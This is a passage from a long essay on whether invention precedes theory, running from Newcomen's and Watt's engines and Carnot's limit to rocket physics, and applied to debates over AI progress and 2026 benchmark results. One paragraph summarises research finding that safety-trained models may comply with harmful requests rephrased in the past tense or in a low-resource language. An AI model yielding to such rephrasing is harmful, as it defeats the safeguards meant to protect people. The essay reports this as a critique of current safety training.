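Anyone who understood the barometer could have done this sum in 1712. Nobody could have calculated how little coal such an engine might burn.

In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli and Blaise Pascal showed that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and others soon tried to use it to do work. Christiaan Huygens proposed driving the air out of a cylinder with gunpowder. In 1690 Denis Papin published a cylinder and piston that used condensing steam instead. He cooled the outside of the cylinder with water, which allowed only three or four strokes a minute, whereas Newcomen's jet of water inside the cylinder allowed 12 or more. Ferguson calls this line of work "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine.

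Whether Newcomen had read any of it is less certain. Jason Crawford (2018), who writes about the history of technology, says that the physicist Robert Hooke corresponded with Newcomen and advised him in 1703 to drive the piston purely by vacuum. But Ferguson says that nothing in the surviving records shows where Newcomen got his ideas, though he thinks we should assume that Newcomen knew Papin's published work. The timing supports that assumption, since people had boiled water for thousands of years and the engine appeared 22 years after Papin's cylinder.

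John Desaguliers, a contemporary of Newcomen, wrote that almost every improvement to the engine had come by chance. The jet of water that condensed the steam may be an example. In one account, cooling water leaked into the cylinder of an experimental engine and condensed the steam so suddenly that the piston smashed through the bottom. Ferguson distrusts the storytellers, but points out that even if this happened, Newcomen, who spent about ten years on the engine, still had to work out from the wreckage what had caused it.

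The steam engine came before thermodynamics, as LeCun says, but its builders understood both the principle that moved the piston and the machine itself. Ferguson says observers could follow the engine's operation once somebody explained it, because every valve and chain was in plain view and had an obvious function. AI engineers can't explain a neural network's weights in this way, so Newcomen understood his machine better than they understand theirs.

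### From one per cent to eight

Builders measured an engine by its duty, the weight of water it could lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. A bushel weighed about 84 pounds. To turn duty into efficiency, take the heating value for British coal in Matthew Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, which is 10,750 British thermal units (Btu) per pound. One Btu is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work:

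84 × 10,750 × 778 ≈ 703 million foot-pounds

A perfect engine and pump would therefore lift 703 million pounds of water by one foot with each bushel. The real ones did much worse:

| Engines | Duty (foot-pounds per bushel) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 million | 0.8% |
| Older Newcomen engines, used as Watt's standard | 7.0 million | 1.0% |
| Newcomen engines with Smeaton's improvements | about 10 million | about 1.5% |
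| Watt's engines in Cornwall, 1793 | 19.6 million | 2.8% |
| Cornish engines, mid-1840s | over 60 million | about 8% |

The first of these figures comes from the engineer John Smeaton, who surveyed fifteen engines, according to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)*. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts Newcomen's original engine lower still, at 0.5 per cent. Smeaton then experimented methodically to find the best proportions and working conditions for the engine, without changing its basic design. The treatise credits his improvements with raising duty, the work done per unit of coal, by 40 to 50 per cent. He found out which proportions used less coal without a theory of heat engines.

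Watt improved the engine by changing its design. In 1763 he was repairing a teaching model of a Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow. At every stroke the jet of cold water chilled the cylinder as well as the steam, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. Cosmos' *Full steam ahead* describes the same waste in full-sized engines. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate chamber, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. According to *The Cornish Pumping Engine*, his engines averaged 17 to 20 million. Ferguson's estimate that Watt's engine was twice as efficient as the best of Newcomen's type fits these figures well. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal they saved, which gave everybody a reason to measure carefully.

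Watt reasoned about where the heat went, so he had some understanding of the principles, but he had no theory connecting heat with work. Neither did the Cornish engineers who roughly tripled his engines' duty by the 1840s, mostly through higher pressures, better use of the steam's expansion and good insulation. This part of the history strongly supports LeCun, because efficiency rose about tenfold from the Newcastle survey to the 1840s, before thermodynamics was of any practical use to the people responsible.

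### Carnot's limit

A mine owner who watched efficiency go from one per cent to three and then to eight could not know whether it would stop at ten per cent or continue to a hundred. In 1824 Carnot showed how to reason about the limit. He argued that heat does work in an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water turns a waterwheel by falling from a height. The steam only carries the heat. So to get more work from the same heat, an engineer should increase the temperature difference, with a hotter boiler or a colder condenser, and let no heat flow from hot to cold without doing work.

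Carnot also argued that no engine can do better than one that works equally well in reverse. Such an engine can run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. Suppose it gets 16 units of work from 100 units of heat, and an inventor claims to get 20 from the same heat at the same temperatures. The inventor's engine could use 16 of its 20 units to drive the reversible engine backwards, returning all 100 units of heat to the boiler. Together, the engines would deliver 4 units of work each cycle, indefinitely, without using up any of the boiler's heat. Carnot assumed this was impossible. The limit must therefore depend only on the temperatures of the boiler and condenser, regardless of the engine's design or whether it uses steam or air.

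Carnot thought of heat as a fluid, called caloric, that passes through the engine without loss, but an engine actually turns some of the heat into work. On the corrected view, the inventor's pair would be drawing its 4 units from the cold condenser. That doesn't violate the conservation of energy, so Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) had to rule it out with a separate principle, now called the second law of thermodynamics, around 1850, about 18 years after Carnot's death. According to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, thermodynamics arose largely because of the steam engine.

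Thomson's colleague William Rankine put the result into plain English for a meeting in Liverpool in 1854. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* quotes his rule (2023), which amounts to this:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold body ÷ temperature of the hot body)

The temperatures count from absolute zero, so one adds 273 to the figure in degrees Celsius. The engines of Newcomen's and Watt's time used steam at roughly 100 °C. With a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is:

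1 − (313 ÷ 373) ≈ 0.16

Such an engine will waste at least 84 per cent of the heat it receives, however well it is built. Watt's engines were 2.8 per cent efficient, so they still had a good deal of room for improvement, although part of their loss was heat that went up the chimney and never reached the steam. The formula also shows that hotter steam raises the limit on efficiency. Steam at about 188 °C, which is at some 160 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, doubles the limit from 16 to 32 per cent.

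Watt could not have discovered the limit by trial and error. Even after a thousand engines had failed to reach 20 per cent efficiency with steam at 100 °C, he could not have ruled out that the next one would. Rankine could have used thermodynamics to reject such an engine without examining it.

### Wrong theories and an overrated engine

Individual builders also lost time because they lacked a sound theory. In the early 1800s the engineer Arthur Woolf tried to use high-pressure steam twice, in a small cylinder and then in a large one. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure would expand to 20 times its volume before falling to atmospheric pressure. Robert Boyle's law for air, from 1662, gives about 2.4 times, which is roughly right for steam too. Woolf therefore made his first cylinder far too small. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*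 recounts that when the engine failed, he kept his theory and looked for leaks in the pistons that weren't there. He got the engine working after years of trial and error, but it was expensive, and he abandoned it after 1824.

Watt wrote in 1769 that a steam engine's cylinder should stay as hot as the steam entering it. Yet for half a century many builders treated insulation as optional, because they thought of steam as something that pushes, like water on a wheel, so they saw no reason to worry about every bit of lost heat.

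Shipbuilders could use the theory once it arrived. John Elder of Glasgow, who belonged to Rankine's circle and probably took his advice on keeping the cylinder hot, revived the two-cylinder engine for ships in the 1850s. His *Valparaiso* burned 25 per cent less coal than a comparable ship with single-cylinder engines. An ordinary ocean steamer of the time burned about five pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. By about 1890 the best engines, which expanded the steam in three stages, burned a pound and a half, an efficiency of about 12 to 16 per cent depending on the coal. Better boilers and decades of small improvements account for part of the improvement.

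However, thermodynamics was a poor guide to which engine would succeed. In his 1854 lecture, Rankine recommended engines that ran on hot air, because air can reach a high temperature without the enormous pressure of steam. His physics was correct, but hot-air engines were only ever used occasionally, for small jobs.

### Boilers that burst

People also died because of the builders' ignorance. Thomas Savery, who patented a steam pump in 1698, is said to have run boilers at eight or ten times atmospheric pressure. They were made of copper and solder, and Carr notes that Savery reportedly fitted no relief valve, although Papin had invented one about 20 years before. Newcomen's boilers were much safer because he needed hardly any pressure. The danger returned with the high-pressure engines of the 1800s. One of Richard Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed four men. An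 official American count for 1816 to 1848 listed 233 steamboat explosions and more than 2,500 deaths.

Engineers disagreed about why steam boilers exploded. According to one popular theory, red-hot boiler plates split the water and released explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory with government money and rejected it. Many boilers had burst for simpler reasons, such as thin or corroded iron, too little water or a tied-down safety valve. Congress passed an effective law on boiler testing and inspection in 1852.

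Carnot's theory would not have prevented most of these deaths, and its case for hotter steam gave engineers a reason to use more dangerous pressures. People needed to know how strong a particular boiler was and how it could fail, and to act on what they already knew. Rahimi was worried about the same kind of ignorance when he asked what would happen if alchemy ran a hospital. LeCun's precedent is a fair defence of building before the theory exists, but it doesn't show that doing so is safe.

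### The rest of the list, and a reactor under a stadium

LeCun's other examples give mixed support to the idea that invention comes before theory. The telescope appeared in 1608, and Johannes Kepler published a theory of it three years later, along with a better design he had worked out on paper. But scholars had already been studying lenses and the bending of light for centuries. The Wrights flew before anyone had a usable general theory of lift, but they had measured lift first.

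For several items on the list, whether the technology came before the theory depends on which theory one chooses. Radio came before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, but after the theory of radio waves. James Clerk Maxwell predicted such waves from his equations in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the laboratory in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi sent messages with them in the 1890s. Like Carnot's theory, Shannon's sets a limit. It gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages without error, and engineers spent decades getting close to it. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, but most of what universities teach as computer science came later.

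The first nuclear reactor is a clear case of theory coming first. Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. Physicists then calculated how many neutrons each splitting atom would have to pass on for the reaction to sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's group built about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite to measure the quantities they needed, and predicted that the full-sized pile would sustain a reaction at its 57th layer. It did so on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a Chicago stadium. No natural reactor was known until 1972, when geologists found the remains of one in Gabon.

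It is hard to imagine anybody building a nuclear reactor by tinkering, as Newcomen built his steam engine. A bad steam engine still pumps some water, so its owner can sell it and its builder can improve it. A pile of uranium and graphite that is slightly too small or too impure can't sustain a chain reaction, and without nuclear theory nobody would have a reason to make it bigger. LeCun's rule works best for machines that are useful even when they work poorly. Deep learning fits this description, which helps explain why tinkering has improved it so much.

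### When failure is hard to see

The mathematical physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf took LeCun's side in *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), arguing that knowledge can flow "uphill", from practice to theory, as well as down. Besides thermodynamics, he cited ships, which people built and improved for thousands of years before physicists wrote down the equations for moving fluids in the nineteenth century. But he added that alchemy had promised too much and delivered too little, and he could only hope that today's tinkering would lead to deeper understanding.

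In a 2019 talk summarised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, LeCun said that Rahimi had confused alchemy with engineering science. Engineering scientists, he said, invent new artefacts by any useful means, including intuition and luck, and theory usually comes afterwards. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who works on the ethics of machine learning, replied that LeCun belongs to a generation that cares about science, whereas many younger people at AI companies care far less about theory. If Gilbert is right, understanding may come late or not at all, because LeCun's account depends on people still wanting to understand a machine after it works.

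Cryptography is a more awkward example. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) mentions that its author, when teaching cryptography, often compares the subject before modern theory to alchemy. Trial and error depends on people seeing their errors. They can see when an engine stops pumping, but a cipher that doesn't work looks the same as one that does to everyone except the enemy reading the messages. People called the Vigenère cipher indecipherable for centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way of breaking it in 1863.

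Some failures of AI systems are similarly hard to see. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists several from research on safety training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A model may refuse a request in plain English but comply if the user puts it in the past tense or in a language with little training data. The paper criticizes companies for waiting until a model is finished and then patching whatever they dislike. It compares this practice to medicine before the germ theory of disease and to early aviation, where people also intervened before they understood what they were working on.

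Medicine is the better comparison. Doctors bled their patients for centuries partly because many patients recovered anyway, so a useless treatment could seem to work. The account of aviation is less convincing. Biderman and colleagues say that flight became predictable engineering only with modern aerodynamics, but they also describe the Wrights' tables of measurements, which the Wrights had used to predict fairly well what their machine would do.

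The paper asks for a theory of how training produces a model's behaviour, and proposes three abilities as signs of progress towards it:

- Predicting a property of the finished model before or during training.
- Intervening when training starts to go wrong, for example by changing the data when a model begins to memorise private text.
- Designing the training so that it reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

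Companies can already predict a language model's error on text, but they can do little to make a model's output match a chosen target. For example, a company might want an image generator to draw women as a given share of engineers. Training it on pictures with that share of women doesn't produce the result, and according to the paper, no existing training method does.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts the word "alchemy" and has given a reason to study training. He says engineers build "a process which builds the thing" rather than building the model directly. Newcomen could explain his engine by explaining his own decisions, because he had designed every part of it. An AI engineer who does the same explains the training process, but may still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer.

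Biderman and colleagues disagree with people who say that engineering is enough. They accept that present methods work, but argue that without a predictive theory nobody can foresee failures or be sure that a fix will carry over to the next model. The history of steam supports a version of this argument. Smeaton's measurements were a good guide to engines like those he had tested, while Carnot's limit applied even to engines that nobody had built. The formulas that predict a language model's error are closer to Smeaton's measurements, because they are curves that researchers have fitted to past training runs and they contain no equivalent of Carnot's limit.

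### Savery's engine or Newcomen's?

In 2017, LeCun was defending methods that had already succeeded at recognising speech and images. He did not claim that tinkering would produce human-level intelligence, and he still doesn't. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He calls it a scientific question that bigger models and more engineering won't settle. This is consistent with his earlier view, since a breakthrough can be an invention that works before anyone has a theory of it.

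The steam engine shows that people can build a useful machine without a full theory of it. It is much less helpful for judging whether AGI is feasible, because Smeaton and Watt already had a working steam engine and were trying to make it burn less coal. A better comparison for AGI is the period before 1712, when people had promising devices but didn't know which of them, if any, would drain a mine.

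Savery demonstrated a model of his steam engine to the Royal Society in 1699, and in 1702 he told mine owners that it would double or treble the country's mining wealth within a few years. The engine sold quite well for supplying water to fountains and buildings, and at least five were still running in France in 1833. But it never succeeded in mines, because lifting water from any great depth required steam at higher pressures than the metalwork of the time could contain. Newcomen solved the problem with a different kind of engine, which used air pressure to do the work. Today's language models are useful too, and their makers also promise a great deal. They are like Newcomen's engine if they only need improvement, but more like Savery's if LeCun is right about the missing breakthroughs. Their present usefulness doesn't show which is the case, just as a mine owner in 1702 couldn't have told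 from the success of Savery's engine with fountains that it would fail in mines.

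## Tall trees, ladders and rockets: progress that may stop short

AI's critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for taking early progress as evidence that the same path leads all the way to the goal. A mine owner in 1702 committed it if he took Savery's success with fountains as a sign that his mine would soon be dry. The critics' usual example is a man trying to reach the Moon. He gets higher each time he climbs a tree, builds a longer ladder or flies a better aeroplane, but he will never reach the Moon that way.

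### Dreyfus's man in a tree

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus compared what AI researchers had promised with what they had done. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. With two years to go, Dreyfus found a recurring pattern of early success on simple tasks, followed by great optimism and then very little progress.

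In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a board of 36 squares. Dreyfus wrote nine years later that the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on all 64. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. Machine translation had also stalled after early progress. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that the early results had misled people because researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

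Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a well-known anthology on AI, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards a flight to the Moon. A man at the top of a 20-metre tree is about a twenty-millionth of the way there. But he can't go further by the same method, so he can't use the distance he has covered to predict when he will arrive.

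The comparison needs a reason to think that intelligence also has a gap. Dreyfus found that reason in the way people play chess. A player notices that a rook is undefended and only then starts working through the possible moves. The player considers fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every possibility. He called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and he thought computers could only count out. He expected them to do well at rote association and simple formal tasks such as logic, to make limited headway with chess, and to get nowhere with everyday language or the recognition of varied, distorted patterns.

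He concluded that progress on the hard tasks would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. He did not rule out machine intelligence. In his analogy, the man in the tree should come down and perhaps discover fire and the wheel.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, was furious. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he wrote that taxi drivers and his maiden Aunt Agatha believed Dreyfus's conclusions as firmly as Dreyfus did and expressed them just as well. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt and reported that Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about the programs of the time, not a prediction.

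Papert's more serious argument was that an outsider can mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes. Later, a metallurgist could make a fundamental contribution to aviation without being able to build an aeroplane, and someone who counted only new flying machines would have missed it. Papert thought it as foolish to judge Greenblatt's work by how well his program played as to judge the Wrights by the twelve seconds of their first flight. Each had made an advance that spectators could not see. The Wrights had given up trying to make an aeroplane that balanced itself and had built one that a pilot could control. Greenblatt had designed his program so that its programmers could easily understand and change it.

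He also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had explained the success of draughts programs partly by saying that a machine could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert put the average number of legal moves in draughts at about seven, which gives:

7²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences of moves

At a millisecond-thousandth, or one microsecond, per sequence, a computer would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Papert assumed only five legal moves at each turn and a few microseconds per sequence, which gave roughly ten years per move and still put a whole game at centuries. Draughts programs couldn't search everything either, so chess differed only in degree. Dreyfus also hadn't asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger would do better, the question on which Moravec later based his case.

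Dreyfus had pointed out that in 1959 a print-reading machine was supposedly imminent while a Moon flight was science fiction, yet by 1965 the Moon project was well under way and no versatile print reader was in sight. Papert replied that the Moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by 1968.

He distinguished four barriers that might stop a project. A Turing barrier is something no finite machine can do, a theory barrier is a gap in knowledge, an economic barrier is a lack of money, and a people barrier is a lack of talented researchers. This distinction is the most useful part of the memo, because all four barriers can look like stagnation from outside. Dreyfus had seen small groups make slow progress on small machines and inferred something close to a Turing barrier.

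Simon and Dreyfus were each partly right. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years after Simon's deadline, largely by counting out moves at enormous speed, so chess didn't need the kind of thinking Dreyfus said it did. But Dreyfus was right that programs built from explicit rules would struggle with ordinary life. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs containing rules that specialists had written down. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense that they hadn't put into the rules.

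Digital computers now translate, hold conversations and recognise faces, which are tasks Dreyfus thought beyond them. They do this with neural networks rather than written rules, so researchers did climb down from Dreyfus's tree. Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described AI as two rival schools, one using logic and the other statistics, and the second has succeeded. In 1965 Dreyfus had quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would naturally work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A neural network is fairly close to that, but engineers run it as a program on a digital computer, the kind of machine Dreyfus had told researchers to give up.

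### The monkey and the benchmark

Bar-Hillel coined the phrase "first-step fallacy", and Hubert Dreyfus made it better known. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists it first among four fallacies that she blames for AI's repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment. She quotes Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. She notes that people had called Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 steps towards general intelligence.

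She says the mistake is easy to make because people name tests after the skill they hope to measure. Programs had beaten the measured human score on a "reading comprehension" test, and journalists reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. But some programs had learned shortcuts, such as statistical patterns in the questions that gave away the answer. She thought the programs lacked common sense, including the basic knowledge of objects, space and other people that infants have.

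Identifying a first-step fallacy shows that an inference is weak, but not that the approach will fail. The Wrights' first glider was also a first step, and it led to a powered airplane. If Mitchell is right about Deep Blue, chess was poor evidence about general intelligence, which leaves open what better evidence there is.

Some of Mitchell's own examples have also aged better than others. She reasonably mocks a prediction that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. But she also lists among the optimists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who said in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In 2026 people argue seriously about whether that has happened. Mitchell expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue, but investment in AI grew enormously in the five years after she wrote.

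### Brooks's aeroplane

The most careful of these comparisons comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory. Brooks (2020), in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, published that December, calls it a more detailed version of the story that longer and longer ladders won't get us to the Moon. (The physicist David Deutsch has a similar story about skyscrapers.)

Brooks compares AI research from 1956 onwards to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first got people into the air. In his analogy, deep learning "cracked the power to weight ratio" around 2010 and made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war within four decades, carried letters of credit and later bluefin tuna around the world, and filled Inca citadels with tourists, which he doubts the Wrights had in mind. He expects today's AI to have effects as large and as hard to predict, and he expects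 people to stay involved in running it for many decades, since most aeroplanes still carry a pilot.

He thinks deep learning will look primitive in retrospect and give way to something better, as early aircraft did. No sensible person would fly regularly in an aeroplane from 1910, and no modern engine works like the engines of that time.

In Brooks's analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon. He says that a hundred years of improvements to the basic design of current AI will not get us there, because improving aeroplanes doesn't turn them into rockets. Rockets share some technology with aeroplanes but depend on different principles and equations. In the analogy, nobody knows how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard it is to get away from the planet. On a larger planet, chemical rockets might never be enough. He says that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly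 either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon.

Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." In surveys of experts about when human-level AI will arrive, his answer is typically ten or twenty times later than the next most pessimistic one, and in another essay he suspects that it will take hundreds of years. So the Moon analogy explains what he believes but gives nobody else a reason to believe it. Someone with the opposite view could just as easily choose Watt's steam engine, which engineers kept improving for decades.

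Two of Brooks's claims are also in tension. He says that we don't know what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, so we can't estimate how hard it is to achieve. He also says that we "surely know" winged aircraft won't take us there. We know this about real aircraft because wings need air to push against, jet engines need its oxygen, and there is practically no air between here and the Moon. To make the comparison work for AI, he would have to say what deep learning depends on that runs out before human level. It could be human writing to learn from, or tasks with answers that a computer can check automatically, but his essay doesn't choose one.

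The history of spaceflight is also more encouraging than he suggests. Less than 66 years passed between the first flight at Kitty Hawk and the first Moon landing. American aircraft companies built most of the Moon rocket. Boeing made the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. Decades of building aeroplanes had given them skilled workers, test methods and factories, even though no aeroplane could make the trip. If AI needs an equivalent of the rocket, the money and computers companies have gained from deep learning may help them build it.

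A reader makes a related objection in an unsigned comment below the essay. The space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, the reader says, but many interesting things lie between today's AI and human-level AI. Ignoring them risks treating the mind as a magic force that a machine acquires all at once or not at all. The reader prefers a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that only living things could produce organic compounds, but chemists gradually learned to make increasingly complicated ones. Useful intermediate steps may tempt people to keep extending an approach that can't reach human-level AI, but they can also become parts of the approach that eventually does.

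The comment describes the years since 2020 better than the empty space does. Language models became more useful in a series of steps, with no obvious gap between one and the next. But a continuous path can be very long. Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, from inorganic materials in 1828, and nearly two hundred years later nobody has made a living cell from simple chemicals.

### How deep the gravity well is

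Brooks's remark about larger planets is easy to check, because the physics is simple. New Space Economy says that the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky first derived the rocket equation in 1897:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

Δv is the change in speed the rocket can achieve, and vₑ is the speed at which its exhaust leaves. The rocket's mass is m₀ at the start and m₁ once it has burned its propellant, and ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, the equation gives the starting mass needed for each tonne of final mass:

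m₀ ÷ m₁ = e^(Δv ÷ vₑ)

*The Rocket Equation*, an interactive calculator, puts the requirement for low Earth orbit at 9.4 kilometres per second. About 7.8 of that is the speed of the orbit itself, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way up. A good chemical rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4 kilometres per second, so:

e^(9.4 ÷ 4) = e^2.35 ≈ 10

The rocket must start with about ten times its final mass, so it is roughly 90 per cent propellant. The Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* puts real rockets at 85 to 90 per cent propellant and less than 2 per cent useful payload.

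Now double the planet's diameter and keep its density the same. Gravity at the surface doubles. The speed of a low orbit is the square root of surface gravity times radius, and both have doubled, so the speed doubles as well. If the losses on the way up also double, the rocket needs 18.8 kilometres per second:

e^(18.8 ÷ 4) = e^4.7 ≈ 110

That leaves less than 1 per cent of the launch mass for engines, tanks and crew. Brooks also mentions a planet 32,000 miles across, four times as wide as Earth. There the ratio is e^9.4, or about 12,000. Each doubling of the planet's diameter squares the ratio, because the rocket has to burn propellant to lift the propellant it will burn later.

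The astronaut Don Pettit has estimated where chemical rockets would fail. He assumed a rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen, the most energetic propellant used to carry people, and is 96 per cent propellant, which he took as the practical limit. *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* gives his answer in its title. Engineers can partly get round that limit by building rockets in stages, which drop their empty tanks on the way up. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes to the Moon, a ratio of over 60. Stages make a difficult journey possible at great expense, but they would be little help with a ratio of 12,000.

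Tsiolkovsky had his equation six years before the Wrights flew, so a well-informed person at Kitty Hawk could have known that the Moon required a different machine and worked out roughly how big it would have to be. AI researchers can use the curves that predict a language model's error to estimate how much more computation or data an improvement needs, but they have no equivalent of the 9.4 kilometres per second a rocket needs to reach orbit. Without one, neither Brooks nor his opponents can show whether deep learning will fall short.

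### Height records in 2026

People therefore argue from results, which have improved quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts a program into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the program has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. In March 2026 the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

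On the same day, the foundation published a second score for Astra of 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages which information stays available to it. The foundation used its standard harness for the 62.7 per cent score, which makes that score comparable with the others. The higher score came with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

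METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), though METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026 METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, because it doesn't consider its tasks reliable beyond that length. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about three months to a little over four.

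These results weigh against the view that the field had stopped advancing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that deep learning works best when rough results are enough. ChatGPT appeared later that year. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when that part was released in July 2025, although Astra was tested on a corrected set of problems.

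But a man climbing a ladder towards the Moon also sets height records. In August 1909 Hubert Latham won a prize at Reims by flying to 155 metres. In December 1910 Georges Legagneux reached 3,100 metres, twenty times as high, so the record had doubled about every three and a half months. If it had kept doubling at that rate, an aeroplane would have reached the Moon around the end of 1915. The record for aircraft with air-breathing engines is 37.65 kilometres, about a ten-thousandth of the way, and a Soviet pilot set it in 1977. Nobody could have predicted this limit from the 1909 and 1910 figures without also knowing that air thins with height.

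According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that machines need to learn an internal model of the physical world. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. Both sceptics can accept the test scores, because they think the tests measure less than people suppose.

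Some evidence supports them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. OpenAI found that people had to step in during more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported in September 2026. Brooks predicted roughly this about pilots, though he was thinking of decades and these figures are only a few weeks or months old.

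### Telling a ladder from a rocket

A new test is most informative when it first appears, before companies can prepare for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the foundation's original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Success on one test of unfamiliar problems had hardly carried over to another, as one would expect if engineers were building a separate ladder for each. The climb to 62.7 per cent in six months has two possible explanations. The newer models may be better at unfamiliar problems in general, or their makers may have trained them on similar games. Another new kind of test would help to tell these explanations apart. If Astra's successors did well on it at once, the first would look much stronger, and if they started near zero again, Mitchell's complaint about shortcuts would still apply.

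Comparing tasks that a computer can mark with tasks that it can't would also help. Companies can train a model on millions of programming and mathematics problems because software can check the answers. If deep learning depends on that checking as an aircraft depends on air, models should keep improving at these problems but progress much more slowly at tasks such as choosing a worthwhile research question or running a school. If both kinds of ability improve together, this particular ceiling probably doesn't exist. The two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied suggest a gap, but two cases with outdated models can't show whether it is closing.

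Dreyfus's version of the claim was easier to test than Brooks's, because he named the tasks that digital computers would fail at. They have since succeeded at many of them. LeCun's claim is also fairly specific. If a system trained mainly on text could run a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, and cope as well as a person when something fell on the floor, that would be strong evidence against it. Brooks says only that we shall need to invent "something else", which is hard to test. Today's leading systems combine a network trained to predict text with training by reward, conventional software tools and separate programs for managing memory. If a system of this kind reached human level, Brooks could say that one of the additions was the rocket, and his opponents could say that the system was still the same aeroplane. To avoid that dispute, they would need to agree now on which changes count as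 a new machine.

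## Visitors in the cabin of a Boeing 747

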